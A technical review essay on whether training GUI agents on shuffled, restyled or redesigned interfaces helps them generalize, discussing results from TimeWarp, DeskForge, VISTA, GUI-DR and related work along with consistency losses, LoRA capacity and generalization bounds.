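The worst mistake is to move a button without updating its target coordinates. Suppose a program reorders the toolbar to Save, Share, Print but keeps the old bounding box for Save. The instruction to click Save is then paired with the point (1203, 40), where Print is now. Clicking the memorized position counts as correct and clicking the button labeled Save counts as wrong, so the error trains the model to memorize positions.

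Such errors are easy to make at scale. *PixelWeb* (2025) reports that automatic labelling of interfaces commonly produces missing, duplicate or meaningless boxes, which can make a model worse. Each alteration to an interface adds a risk that the program will label an element incorrectly or miss it.

A correct bounding box can also be useless for training if the screenshot and instruction don't give the model enough information to locate the target. A shuffle might push the Save button below the visible part of the page or under a banner, so the model could only guess where it is. Or the page might contain twelve "Add to cart" buttons, only one of which is the target. The user's click in the original recording showed which one was meant, but the instruction "Click on 'Add to cart'" doesn't, so the loss penalizes the model for clicking any of the other eleven.

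Wang and colleagues removed such examples and extremely unrealistic pages from their test set by hand. They don't report a similar review of the training set, which relied on the teacher model.

Some unrealistic pages are harmless. Tobin and colleagues' checkered tables looked nothing like furniture, but the network still worked on real tables because texture had no bearing on where an object was. Wang and colleagues accept some pages that would never appear on a production website, arguing that an odd colour combination can still expose a model's reliance on colour. That is a good argument for testing, but in training an unrealistic layout can do harm that an odd texture doesn't, because layout conventions are useful. A model that trains only on pages with the search box in a random place may unlearn that search boxes are usually at the top, and then do slightly worse on ordinary websites.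 Keeping some original pages in the training data reduces this risk.

Other shuffles change the task. If the goal is to open the first search result, reordering the results changes which link is correct, even if the program keeps track of the old link. Order also matters for the days of a calendar, the steps of a form and a list of flights sorted by price. A label such as "First Name" has to stay next to its input field, or nobody could tell what to type there. A safer program would shuffle only groups whose order is arbitrary, such as the buttons in a toolbar, and would move a label and its field together. Deciding which groups qualify requires some understanding of the page, so simply shuffling the code is not enough.

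Recordings of whole tasks break more easily than recordings of single steps. A recorded click at (1203, 40) fails after the layout is shuffled, and so might "press Tab three times" or "scroll down 300 pixels", which don't specify a target whose new position could be tracked. If one step goes wrong, the screens that follow no longer match the recording. Websites change enough to cause this even without deliberate shuffling. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, investigated why test cases based on Mind2Web recordings fail when run later.

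GUI-DR avoids the problem by treating every step as a separate example. As a result, its data can't teach an agent to recover from a wrong click or to cope with a toolbar that stays in its new order throughout a task. A developer could avoid this limitation by using a working app, such as those in OpenApps. They could store each step as "click the element called Save", replay the task in the altered app, record the new coordinates and keep the run only if it reached the required result.

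### Penalizing a change of behaviour

Even if the altered pages are flawless, a large model could learn a separate rule for each version and then fail on a new one. The randomized loss trains the model to answer correctly on every version, but doesn't require it to reach those answers in the same way.

Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of this in simple games. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. When the background colour varied over an eighth of all possible colours, an agent trained by plain randomization learned more slowly than one that always played on white. When the colour varied over half of them, the agent also ended with worse scores, and its performance varied widely between colours. Its internal representation of the game also differed between colours. In a car-racing game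 with every background colour allowed, an agent trained by plain randomization failed to learn at all.

Their remedy was to let the agent play on one version only and add a penalty if its internal features changed when the same screen changed colour:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,\lVert f_\theta(s) - f_\theta(\phi(s))\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary RL loss. In the second, $s$ is a screen from play, $\phi(s)$ is the same screen in another colour, $f_\theta$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. With the penalty, the CartPole agent learned about as fast as one trained only on a white background, and it scored consistently well on the other colours. The car-racing agent also learned to drive and handled a wide range of backgrounds.

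Slaoui and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be an agent's expected total rewards under two colourings, $r_{\max}$ the largest possible reward per step, and $\gamma$ the discount applied to later rewards. If $K$ limits how much the agent's action probabilities can change per unit of change in the picture, then

$$|\eta_1-\eta_2| \le \frac{2\,r_{\max}K}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\lVert\phi_1-\phi_2\rVert_\infty$$

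A smaller $K$ therefore limits how much performance can vary. But when $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor multiplying $K$ is 20,000 times the maximum reward, so the bound supports the idea but guarantees little in practice.

The penalty on feature differences works for a change of background colour, where the right action stays the same and the features should too. It can't be applied unchanged when buttons move. If the Save button moves, the features have to change, because the model needs them to work out where to click. A strong penalty would push the model to discard the location information that randomization should make it use.

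Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, solved a similar problem for agents that call software tools by name. Their alterations rename the tools, shuffle the list and add inferior copies. Since their program makes these changes, it knows which tool in the altered list corresponds to which in the original. They match the tools and compare the model's probabilities $p'_k$ on the altered interface with its probabilities $p_k$ on the original:

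$$D_{\text{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_k p'_k \ln \frac{p'_k}{p_k}$$

This is 0 if the model makes equivalent choices with equal probability, and it grows as the choices diverge.

The penalty helped, but less than the varied interfaces did. The table shows average accuracy on function-calling tasks altered in ways that weren't used in training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 40.6% | 76.4% |
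| RL with varied interfaces and neutral tool names | 54.2% | 79.7% |
| The same, with the consistency penalty | 56.1% | 80.7% |

Each method was trained only once, so the last one or two points could partly be luck. How the alterations were designed mattered more. When Tajdini and colleagues added just one near-duplicate tool to each list without shuffling, the smaller model learned to choose by position. On a test where it had to pick the cheaper of two equivalent tools, it scored 70.8% when the right tool came first and 16.5% when the other tool came first.

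No published work appears to have tested a consistency penalty on GUI agents with shuffled or redesigned screens. The closest method, from *VISTA* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), changes how RL groups its attempts. The model makes each of its eight attempts on a different crop of the screenshot, rather than making them all on the same image. Each crop is 90% as wide and high as the original, and the target's box is recalculated to match. A model that repeats a remembered point may then succeed on some crops and fail on others, which gives RL a difference in reward to learn from. The share of groups with mixed results rose from under 5% to about 20%.

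After this training, Qwen3-VL-8B had a flip rate of 5.8% when the crop changed, compared with 8.3% after ordinary RL, but Qiu and colleagues measured this on training examples, using the same kind of crop as in training. On ScreenSpot-Pro, accuracy rose from 63.4% with ordinary RL to 65.8%. The different crops alone accounted for less than a point of that gain, and the rest came with a second component, which shows the model the correct answer once one of its own attempts has succeeded.

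Cropping also does little to move a button near the edge of the screen. Every crop has to contain the Save button at the top right, so the button stays near the top right of the crop. By the VISTA formulas, the old answer of (940, 50) would still hit the button in about three quarters of the possible crops.

A closer equivalent for GUI agents would use Tajdini and colleagues' method but match buttons instead of tools. Suppose a model gives Save, Share and Print probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% on the original toolbar. After the shuffle moves Print to Save's old corner, it gives them 10%, 5% and 85%. The penalty would be about 2.2 nats. It would be zero if each button kept the same probability after the shuffle, even if the model wrongly chose Print on both screens, so the ordinary loss would still have to teach the right answer. Models that mark image regions, like the one in *GUI-Actor*,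 already produce probabilities that a developer could add up for each button. For models that write coordinates as text, the developer would have to sum over every coordinate pair inside the button.

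## Does training on several versions of an interface help on versions not seen?

Agents trained on several versions of an interface have so far done better on a new version than agents trained on only one. But they also had more demonstrations, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from variety. The evidence covers phones, websites and desktops, and nearly all of it comes from open models with at most 8 billion parameters.

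### Thirty-five simulated phones

In an early trial in 2024, Lee and colleagues set up 45 configurations of a simulated Android device, 35 for training and 10 for testing. The configurations differ in icon placement and size, wallpaper, language and device model. Every training configuration is a Pixel 3 phone. The test configurations add three other phones, a tablet and three new language settings. Changing the language also moves icons, because Android lists apps alphabetically in the phone's language.

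One of their agents worked from screenshots and could tap only at 378 fixed grid positions. It shrank each screenshot to 128 by 256 pixels, so each position covered roughly 9 by 9 pixels. Two pre-trained networks encoded the screenshot and the instruction. The agent learned by imitating demonstrations of six tasks, including setting an alarm, dialling a number and (in the Language task) finding the settings page for adding a language.

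The agent that Lee and colleagues trained completed the Language task more than 90% of the time in the training configurations and less than 60% of the time in the test configurations. Part of this drop may be because the test configurations are harder. GPT-4o, which they had not trained on any of these configurations, completed 55.7% of the benchmark's 131 tasks on a plain phone and 42.8% on a phone with moved and enlarged icons, a new wallpaper and Korean text.

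Lee and colleagues tested the effect of variety by training the image-based agent on either 7 or 35 configurations. Its success rate on the Language task in the test configurations was 23% after training on 7 and 53% after training on 35. These rates match 7 and 16 successes in 30 attempts (three runs over ten configurations). The number of demonstrations also rose from 42 to 210, because the experts had recorded each of the six tasks once per configuration.

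Variety is still the more likely cause. Lee and colleagues asked the demonstrators to take the best route as consistently as possible, so extra recordings on the same seven phones would have been nearly identical to the first ones and would have taught the agent little.

Variety in training may have been especially valuable for this agent because its output layer scores each cell of a grid. If no demonstration contains a tap in a given cell, training only pushes that cell's score down, and the agent will rarely choose it on a new phone. Training on more configurations puts icons in more cells. A model that writes coordinates as digits might gain less, since it can combine familiar digits into a new position. But the models that Li and colleagues trained with a region of the screen missing also had some trouble choosing positions absent from their training.

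Lee and colleagues also ran a small RL experiment. They trained one agent on a single configuration, rewarding each completed step of dialling 911. The agent learned the task on that configuration but failed on a slightly different phone. They didn't repeat the experiment with more configurations.

### One plan, replayed on every version

A click recorded on one version of a website rarely works after a redesign, so demonstrations for six versions would normally have to be recorded six times. Ishmam and Marino avoid most of that work in TimeWarp, their benchmark with a wiki, a news site and a shop. Versions 1 to 5 of each site follow web design from its early years to the present, and version 6 is a plain, minimal interface not tied to any era. The 231 goals are the same in every version, and people achieved 97.1% of them whichever version they used. Ishmam and Marino used 128 goals for training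 and the other 103 for testing.

Their recording method, TimeTraj, has four steps:

1. A group of language models drafts a plan from the goal and its correct answer.
2. A person corrects the draft while using one version of the site. The person adds checkpoints and leaves out anything specific to that version.
3. GPT-5 follows the corrected plan on all six versions, with at most 30 steps each time.
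4. An automatic check of the final answer keeps the successful runs.

This produced 757 usable recordings out of a possible 768. In a small trial without the human corrections, GPT-5 succeeded only 60% to 70% of the time. Its failures would also have been uneven across designs. A teacher that struggles with one design supplies fewer examples of it, so the student ends up weaker on that design too. On 20 goals that Ishmam and Marino timed, correcting a plan took a person 27 seconds on average, while ordinary recording took nearly two minutes.

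At every step, GPT-5 writes down its thinking, its plan and notes for later, followed by an action. Plain imitation trains the student only on the action. Ishmam and Marino's variant, TimeWarp-BC, trains it on everything the teacher wrote:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,y)}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid h)\big], \qquad y = (\text{thinking, plan, notes, action})$$

Here $h$ is the current page together with the agent's earlier responses. One test goal is to find out which of two plane crashes killed more people. The trained agent's plan begins with typing the first headline into the search box and pressing Enter, and its action is to fill element 23 with that headline. The plan would suit all six versions of the news site, and only the number 23 depends on the page. The extra text may help because most of what the student learns to write stays true after a redesign. Ishmam and Marino give a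 simpler explanation, that their tasks require planning and memory, which plain imitation doesn't teach.

The extra text made a large difference to Qwen-3 4B. On version 6, it scored 23.3% when trained only on actions, 25.9% with thinking added, 29.5% with plans added, and 38.5% with everything.

### The version left out

Ishmam and Marino tested generalization by training agents with TimeWarp-BC on version 1, version 5, or versions 1 to 5, and then running them on all six versions. The table shows the success rates for Qwen-3 4B.

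| Trained on | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on version 1 raised the agent's score by one point on version 1 and lowered it by nine on version 5. It made almost no difference on version 2, and the losses grew from version 3 to version 5. Harder designs don't fully explain these losses, because the untrained model scored only about three points lower on version 5 than on version 1. The agent therefore learned something specific to version 1's design.

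The agent trained on five versions scored 29.7% on the unseen version 6, 6.7 points more than the untrained model. It improved by an average of 11.4 points on the versions it had trained on, so nearly 60% of the benefit carried over to the new design.

The other two models differ a good deal from Qwen-3 4B. The next table shows success on version 6 only, and its last column is for agents that had also trained on version 6.

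| Model | Untrained | Trained on v1 | Trained on v5 | Trained on v1 to v5 | Trained on v1 to v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 23.0% | 12.9% | 17.8% | 29.7% | 38.5% |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | 29.5% | 13.3% | 15.9% | 27.9% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.8% | 11.7% | 16.5% | 26.2% | 27.5% |

All three models did much better on version 6 after training on five versions than after training on one. But Qwen-3 4B Thinking, a variant that reasons at length before answering, still scored slightly lower than it had before training. For that model, training on five versions mostly avoided the harm caused by training on one. Llama could hardly operate a website before training, so part of its large gain came from learning basic website use.

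The last column is encouraging. Training on version 6 itself changed the result by only about a point for two of the three models, so they did about as well without having seen the design. The third, Qwen-3 4B, gained 8.8 points from that training, but it also gained an average of 6.3 points on the five older versions, so most of its improvement wasn't specific to version 6.

Differences of a few points could be due to chance, though. Qwen-3 4B's 6.7-point gain amounts to about seven of the 103 test goals. Results for similar training also vary between Ishmam and Marino's comparisons. In the comparison of text types, Qwen-3 4B trained only on actions scored 23.3% on version 6, but in the main results it scored 16.5% after training on six versions and 18.1% after training on version 6 alone.

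Version 6 is also an easy version to test on. Its shop pages average about 4 links and buttons, compared with 21 to 35 in the other versions, and the untrained Qwen-3 4B did better on it than on any other version. Real redesigns often add clutter. Training on the other five versions and testing on version 5, which has pop-up advertisements, would be harder, but Ishmam and Marino don't report such a test.

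### Element numbers, not coordinates

These trained agents all read the accessibility tree instead of looking at a screen, and they acted by giving an element's number. In Ishmam and Marino's example, the tree lists each element's number, role and label without coordinates. These agents' results therefore can't show whether an agent memorizes a point on the screen, or whether training on varied interfaces prevents it.

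The agents could still have memorized element numbers, the order of links or a sequence of steps. Memorized steps probably explain part of the decline on version 5. On the old news site, an agent types directly into the search box. Version 5 hides the box behind an icon that the agent has to click first. Ishmam and Marino found that agents often got this wrong. The shop's workflow also changed, with product details on separate pages in versions 1 to 3 and in tabs on the product page in versions 4 and 5.

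Redesigns may matter more to agents that use images. Ishmam and Marino tested Qwen3-VL 8B without fine-tuning on the six versions. Its success rate ranged from 19.4% to 27.5% when it read the accessibility tree, and from 2.6% to 21.4% when it used a screenshot with numbered marks on the page's elements. They didn't fine-tune any agent on screenshots, but the GPT-5 recordings they released include screenshots of every page, so other researchers could train an image-based agent on the same goals and versions.

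### Variety or quantity?

Each version supplied about 126 recordings, so the agent that trained on five versions had about 630. If all the agents made the usual three passes through their data, it also had about five times as many updates to its weights. Updates alone can matter. When Qwen-3 4B trained on all six versions, three passes instead of one raised its success on version 6 from 31.4% to 38.5% without any new data, which is slightly more than the whole gain on the unseen version. (Five passes lowered it to 30.1%.)

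Plain imitation is a useful comparison because Ishmam and Marino also increased the number of versions and recordings together in that setting. The table gives Qwen-3 4B's average success over all six versions. The untrained model scored 20.4%.

| What the model learned to write | One version | Several versions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 19.5% (v6) | 18.5% (v1 to v6) |
| Thinking, plan, notes and actions | 16.1% (v1), 17.1% (v5) | 31.0% (v1 to v5), 37.7% (v1 to v6) |

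Training the model on six versions, with six times as many recordings, did not help when it learned only from actions. Training it on the full text GPT-5 had written, but on only one version, left it worse than the untrained model. It improved only when it learned from the full text on six versions. The other two models behaved similarly. Using several versions changed their scores by no more than four points with actions only, but roughly doubled them with the full text.

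One explanation is that plans and notes let the model learn what the versions have in common. Another is that 126 recordings are too few to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to plan and take notes, but 630 are enough. Ishmam and Marino tested sample size and found that plain imitation on version 6 stopped improving as they added recordings, while TimeWarp-BC on all six versions kept improving at a roughly constant rate. This doesn't show which explanation is right because, as they acknowledge, the two settings differ in both the text that the model learns and the number of versions.

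A shortage of data can't easily explain everything in the results, though. Training on version 1 left Qwen-3 4B no worse on version 1 but much worse on version 5. If too little data had simply damaged the model, it should have done worse on both. At least this harm seems to come from seeing a single design, and examples of other designs are an obvious cure. (Qwen-3 4B Thinking did get worse on both, falling from 29.1% to 14.6% on version 1 itself, so for that model general damage is a better explanation.)

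More training data doesn't always help either. When Ishmam and Marino trained their agents on recordings from WebArena-Lite, a different set of websites, before training them on TimeWarp, success on version 6 fell.

The existing recordings would be enough to separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. Researchers could randomly assign each of the 128 training goals to one of the five versions and train only on the recording of that goal in that version. The agent would then have about as many recordings, goals and updates as one trained on version 1, so any advantage on version 6 would come from variety.

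A developer with a fixed budget might instead consider training on more goals rather than more versions. TimeWarp repeats the same 128 goals on five versions, and the same 640 recordings could cover 640 different goals on one version. New goals would teach the agent more about the site and might lead it to pages it otherwise wouldn't visit. No published trial seems to have compared the two approaches. With TimeTraj, adding versions takes less human time than adding goals, since a person has to write and check every new goal but can reuse a plan on every version.

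Training also takes computing time. Ishmam and Marino updated all the weights of their models, and they report that LoRA did significantly worse at ranks of 4, 8 and 16.

### A bound on the next redesign

Ishmam and Marino also give a theoretical argument for variety. Suppose that redesigns come at random from some population of possible versions. An agent trains on $k$ of them, with $M$ steps from each. Let $\hat{L}(\theta)$ be its average loss on the training data and $L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$ its expected loss on a new version from the same population. If $B$ is the largest possible loss on one step and $|\Theta|$ is the number of possible weight settings, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

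$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) \;\le\; \hat{L}(\theta) + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4|\Theta|/\delta)}{2kM}} + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4|\Theta|/\delta)}{2k}}$$

The first square root accounts for sampling only some of the steps in each version, and it shrinks as the total amount of data, $kM$, grows. The second accounts for sampling only some of the possible versions, and it shrinks only as $k$ grows. Going from one version to five would cut the second term by 55%, but a million more recordings of version 1 would not change it. The Save button problem arises for the same reason, since more recordings of the same editor never distinguish a position rule from a meaning rule.

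The proof is correct (Ishmam and Marino checked it by computer), but the bound is far too loose to predict anything. A model with 4 billion 16-bit weights has up to $2^{64{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\ln|\Theta|$ is about 44 billion. With five versions, the last term is about 67,000 times $B$, although the loss can never exceed $B$. The term would fall below $B$ only with more than 22 billion versions. Ishmam and Marino acknowledge that the constants are very large, that the versions of a real website follow one another and aren't random draws, and that the bound applies to the imitation loss, which is only indirectly related to success.

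Their second result drops the assumption of random redesigns. It defines the discrepancy between versions $u$ and $v$ as the largest difference that any weight setting could show between its losses on the two:

$$\text{disc}(u,v) = \sup_{\theta}\,\lvert L_u(\theta) - L_v(\theta)\rvert$$

For an unseen version $u$, the loss then satisfies

$$L_u(\theta) \;\le\; \min_{v}\,\{\,L_v(\theta) + \text{disc}(u,v)\,\}$$

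where $v$ ranges over the training versions. An additional training version can lower this minimum but never raise it. If the discrepancy grows as designs diverge, the bound also fits the way that the agent trained on version 1 did worse on each later version.

However, the discrepancy covers every possible setting of the weights, including ones that memorize version $v$ perfectly and fail completely on $u$. It could therefore be close to its maximum for any two versions that a model can tell apart, even if the designs look much alike. Estimating it also requires data from the new version. Ishmam and Marino treat the bound as an indication of direction, which seems right. The theory gives a reason to prefer new versions to more recordings of an old one, but no way to calculate how many versions are enough.

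### Training on one version after another

A developer might fine-tune an existing agent each time a website is redesigned. Ishmam and Marino tried this with Qwen-3 4B and Llama-3.1 8B, training each model for one pass on version 6, then for one pass on version 1. Both models did worse on version 6 after the second stage than after the first.

Ishmam and Marino suggest that this could be catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. But it can also happen without forgetting, since Qwen-3 4B did ten points worse on version 6 after training only on version 1. Training on version 1 seems to teach habits that hurt performance on version 6, whether or not the agent has trained on version 6 before.

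A developer who needs the agent only for the current design could accept the loss, but the table of held-out results suggests that an agent trained on a single version performs poorly after the next redesign. Training on old and new versions together looks safer. With TimeTraj, it also requires little extra human work, because GPT-5 can replay the saved plans whenever a site changes, unless the redesign has removed something a plan depends on.

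### Unseen desktops, with screenshots and clicks

The closest equivalent for models that click on screenshots is *DeskForge* (October 2026). Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues fine-tuned four open models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on 200,000 examples, each with a screenshot, an instruction and the element to click. Their software opens real Linux applications and varies the window size, window position, resolution and theme, with themes that imitate Windows, macOS and several styles of Linux. They kept one theme, one resolution and three applications out of training.

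The table shows the share of targets each model hit before and after training. The first results column covers new window arrangements with familiar themes, resolutions and applications.

| Model | New arrangement only | Unseen theme | Unseen application | Unseen resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 78.6% → 90.1% | 74.0% → 87.4% | 76.1% → 87.5% | 76.3% → 85.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65.0% → 87.4% | 59.3% → 83.4% | 61.5% → 83.8% | 47.6% → 71.1% |
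| UI-R1-3B | 41.3% → 88.3% | 40.2% → 84.3% | 35.6% → 83.8% | 34.9% → 82.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 16.3% → 89.0% | 12.1% → 85.4% | 14.2% → 84.5% | 6.6% → 81.6% |

A model that had memorized the training desktops should have developed a large gap between familiar and unseen conditions that it didn't have before, and none of the four did. After training, the models did only 3 to 4 points worse with the unseen theme than with familiar ones. InternVL3.5-8B did 16 points worse at the unseen resolution, but it had already done 17 points worse there before training. The gains themselves are little evidence about layouts. Gemma4-E4B went from 16% to 89% on familiar themes, so it must have learned mainly how to point at things on a desktop.

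Memorized layouts could still help a model on these tests. A new theme changes an application's style, but the buttons may keep their arrangement within the window, so a model could remember where Save is relative to the window's corner. The unseen applications are a better check, but Gurbuz and colleagues counted a scene as unseen if any of the three reserved applications appeared in it, and about nine in ten of their screens show at least two applications. Some of the targets in these scenes probably belong to applications seen in training that are open in neighbouring windows.

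Gurbuz and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on 200,000 examples with a single theme and a fixed arrangement of windows. Such a model might have done just as well, since the base models performed about equally in all four conditions, except for InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma4-E4B at the new resolution. The results therefore show that a model can train on varied desktops without becoming dependent on them, but not that the variety was necessary. Wang and colleagues found no gain from altered screenshots when they fine-tuned a model on altered web pages.

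## Why did training on altered screenshots bring no gain?

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5-7B on web pages altered with GUI-DR, then tested the resulting models on the same 390 steps they had used before. The trained models performed no better on zoomed or shuffled pages than the original model. Interface randomization may not work on screenshots, but the result has several other possible explanations.

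### Type, amount and source

The first of three experiments varied the type of alteration. Three copies of the model were trained on 6,500 examples each: one on restyled pages with shuffled elements, one on pages with smaller text or 70% zoom, and one on a mixture of all these. The second compared training on 6,500 examples of the mixture with training on 24,935. The third compared training on altered pages with training on the 25,000 real examples from GTA1's five datasets. Every run used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with rank-8 LoRA, which trained 0.042% of the weights.

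| Training examples | Hits on unaltered pages | Points lost at 70% zoom (named / relational targets) | Flip rate after shuffling (named / relational targets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 / 5.4 | 11.2% / 19.1% |
| 6,500 restyled and shuffled | 63.1% | 5.8 / 5.6 | 14.0% / 18.1% |
| 6,500 zoomed or with smaller text | 63.1% | 5.8 / 6.0 | 13.8% / 18.8% |
| 6,500 of all types | 63.1% | 5.5 / 5.6 | 14.1% / 18.7% |
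| 24,935 of all types, one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 / 5.4 | 13.8% / 18.6% |
| 24,935 of all types, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 / 5.8 | 15.6% / 21.4% |
| 25,000 real, one pass | 62.9% | 5.8 / 5.4 | 13.8% / 18.8% |

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that the training "degrades performance rather than improving it", but for most of these models the drop is tiny. The hit rate on unaltered pages comes from 1,560 trials, so a fall from 63.3% to 63.1% means about three fewer hits. The untrained model scored 63.0% in their main evaluation and 63.3% in this one, a larger difference than training on 6,500 examples made.

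Only the model trained for three passes over the larger set clearly got worse, by 1.9 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the amount of data, but a model trained for one pass over the same examples dropped by only 0.4 points, so the repetition probably did more harm. The set also contains up to eight versions of each page, so three passes could show the model the same target 24 times.

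The worst single result also followed training on about 25,000 examples. On zoomed pages with named targets, the hit rate fell from 85.3% to 77.2%. Zooming lowered the three-pass model's hit rate on named targets by 5.9 points, compared with 5.6 before training, so most of the 8.1-point drop seems to reflect a general loss of accuracy that also affected ordinary pages.

The evidence is firmer that robustness didn't improve. Zooming out still lowered every trained model's score by 5.4 to 6.0 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 23 of 24 tests. Training on shuffled pages didn't reduce flips on shuffled pages either. The flip rate rose from 11.2% to 14.0% for named targets and fell from 19.1% to 18.1% for relational ones, for a total of 250 flips instead of 236. With 390 steps, an improvement of a point or two could have gone unnoticed, but the disappearance of the whole zoom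 loss would have been clear.

### Too few trainable weights

Wang and colleagues suspect that rank-8 LoRA had too little capacity to learn a general rule about scale. In symbols, LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are the two thin matrices, $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If $W$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, the correction has $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ trainable numbers. For a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, a typical size in a 7-billion-parameter model, rank 8 means training 57,344 numbers instead of 12.8 million. The correction can then change the matrix's output in only eight independent directions.

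Whether that is too few seems to depend on the task. In the closest comparison, *GuirlVG* used reinforcement learning (RL) to train Qwen2.5-VL to locate interface elements. After 500 steps, the model scored 87.5% on ScreenSpot with all its weights trained and 87.4% with LoRA. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), rank 4 did as well as rank 64 when adapting image-recognition networks, and training all 300 million weights of the larger network brought no measurable advantage.

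Multi-step procedures seem to need more capacity. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on 2,700 conversations about insurance claims. A judge model gave it 4.47 for task success after full fine-tuning and 2.10 after LoRA at rank 128. Ishmam and Marino's web agents, which also carried out long tasks, did worse with LoRA too. Wang and colleagues tested single clicks, so the evidence from *GuirlVG* is more relevant to their work, although RL and SFT may need different amounts of capacity.

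The three-pass result also shows that the small correction was large enough to change the model's behaviour, though only for the worse. Wang and colleagues don't report the learning rate or how far the training loss fell. Without those figures, we can't tell whether the model failed to learn its training pages or learned them and gained nothing on new ones.

Raising only the rank might not settle the question, because the comparison could miss a gain from a higher rank. With $\alpha$ fixed, the factor $\alpha/r$ shrinks as the rank grows, so a larger correction can learn more slowly. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) recommends adjusting the scaling or the learning rate to compensate. With suitable settings, a high rank beat the best rank-8 result by 3.3 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

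Full fine-tuning on altered screenshots has produced a gain in at least one trial, but that trial did not move any buttons. *Imagine to Act* (Ning, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used an image-editing model to give phone screenshots new colours, icons and themes while keeping the layout. Qwen3-VL-4B completed 42.7% of AndroidWorld tasks after training on real recordings alone and 47.4% when restyled screenshots were added. The difference is five or six tasks out of 116, from one training run each. The experiment has no LoRA version for comparison. Because the targets stayed in place, an agent that clicks remembered positions would also get the restyled examples right.

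### A loss that doesn't reward the right thing

The second explanation concerns the SFT loss. Wang and colleagues point out that cross-entropy rewards the correct output but gives no direct signal about the spatial relations behind it. A model can therefore learn to write plausible coordinates without getting better at representing the page.

What an agent needs here is called equivariance. If $f(o)$ is its click on screen $o$ and $\phi$ is an alteration that moves the target, then

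$$f(\phi(o)) = \phi(f(o))$$

In words, the click should move with the button. The SFT loss doesn't include this equation, but a model that clicks the right point on both versions of a page satisfies it for that page. Training on altered pages therefore penalizes violations, but only on pages in the training set.

In image classifiers, this indirect pressure has a measurable effect. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, found that training on altered images made networks more equivariant. Reducing the networks' capacity also made them more equivariant, which suggests that a model doesn't always need more trainable weights to learn a regular response to movement. But in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023), a network trained on altered images became less consistent under shifts when patches of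 the test images were missing, while a network built to be shift-equivariant stayed perfectly consistent.

The loss is an even less convincing explanation for the zoom result, because the model didn't need a general rule to improve. GUI-DR zoomed both the training and test pages to 70%, so the model could have done better on the test by learning 70% zoom as a second familiar scale. If it had done that and then failed at 85% zoom, the lack of a reward for equivariance would be a good explanation.

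If the SFT loss were preventing a gain, altered screenshots should help more under RL. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with SFT and with RL, each with and without cropped copies of the screenshots. The table shows accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Training method | Without crops | With crops | Gain from crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.8% | 60.5% | 0.7 points |
| RL (GRPO) | 63.4% | 64.0% | 0.6 points |

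RL did better overall, but the crops helped about equally under either method. VISTA's grouping of attempts across crops did only slightly better on its own, at 64.3%. These differences are too small to rely on, especially since the untrained model scored 52.7% in one of Qiu and colleagues' comparisons and 54.6% in another.

Their consistency test supports the same conclusion. Ordinary RL had already cut the untrained model's 17.3% flip rate by about half, so most of the improvement came without training on crops. Part of that improvement probably reflects higher accuracy, because a model that hits nearly every target has fewer outcomes that can flip.

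Models trained with cross-entropy can also improve on altered screens if the rest of their training is different. *ReGUIDE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first used RL to train Qwen2.5-VL to reason in words about where an element is. It then used SFT on full screenshots paired with crops from them. The model had to produce the same reasoning for both images, such as "the first icon in the top row", but adjust the coordinates.

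The second stage raised accuracy on ScreenSpot from 83.3% to 84.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 85.6% to 89.1% for the 7-billion-parameter one. It also taught the models to aim for the centre of each target, and Lee, Kim and colleagues didn't run the same stage without crops, so better aim or extra training may explain part of the gain. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that cross-entropy training can't benefit from altered screens at all.

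### Learning the quirks of the altered pages

Wang and colleagues also suggest that the model learned artefacts, peculiarities of the altered pages that are irrelevant to finding a button. For instance, a model might learn how menus look in GUI-DR's translucent theme. They report that training on altered pages caused larger performance drops on the alterations it included, while training on real data caused a uniform decline.

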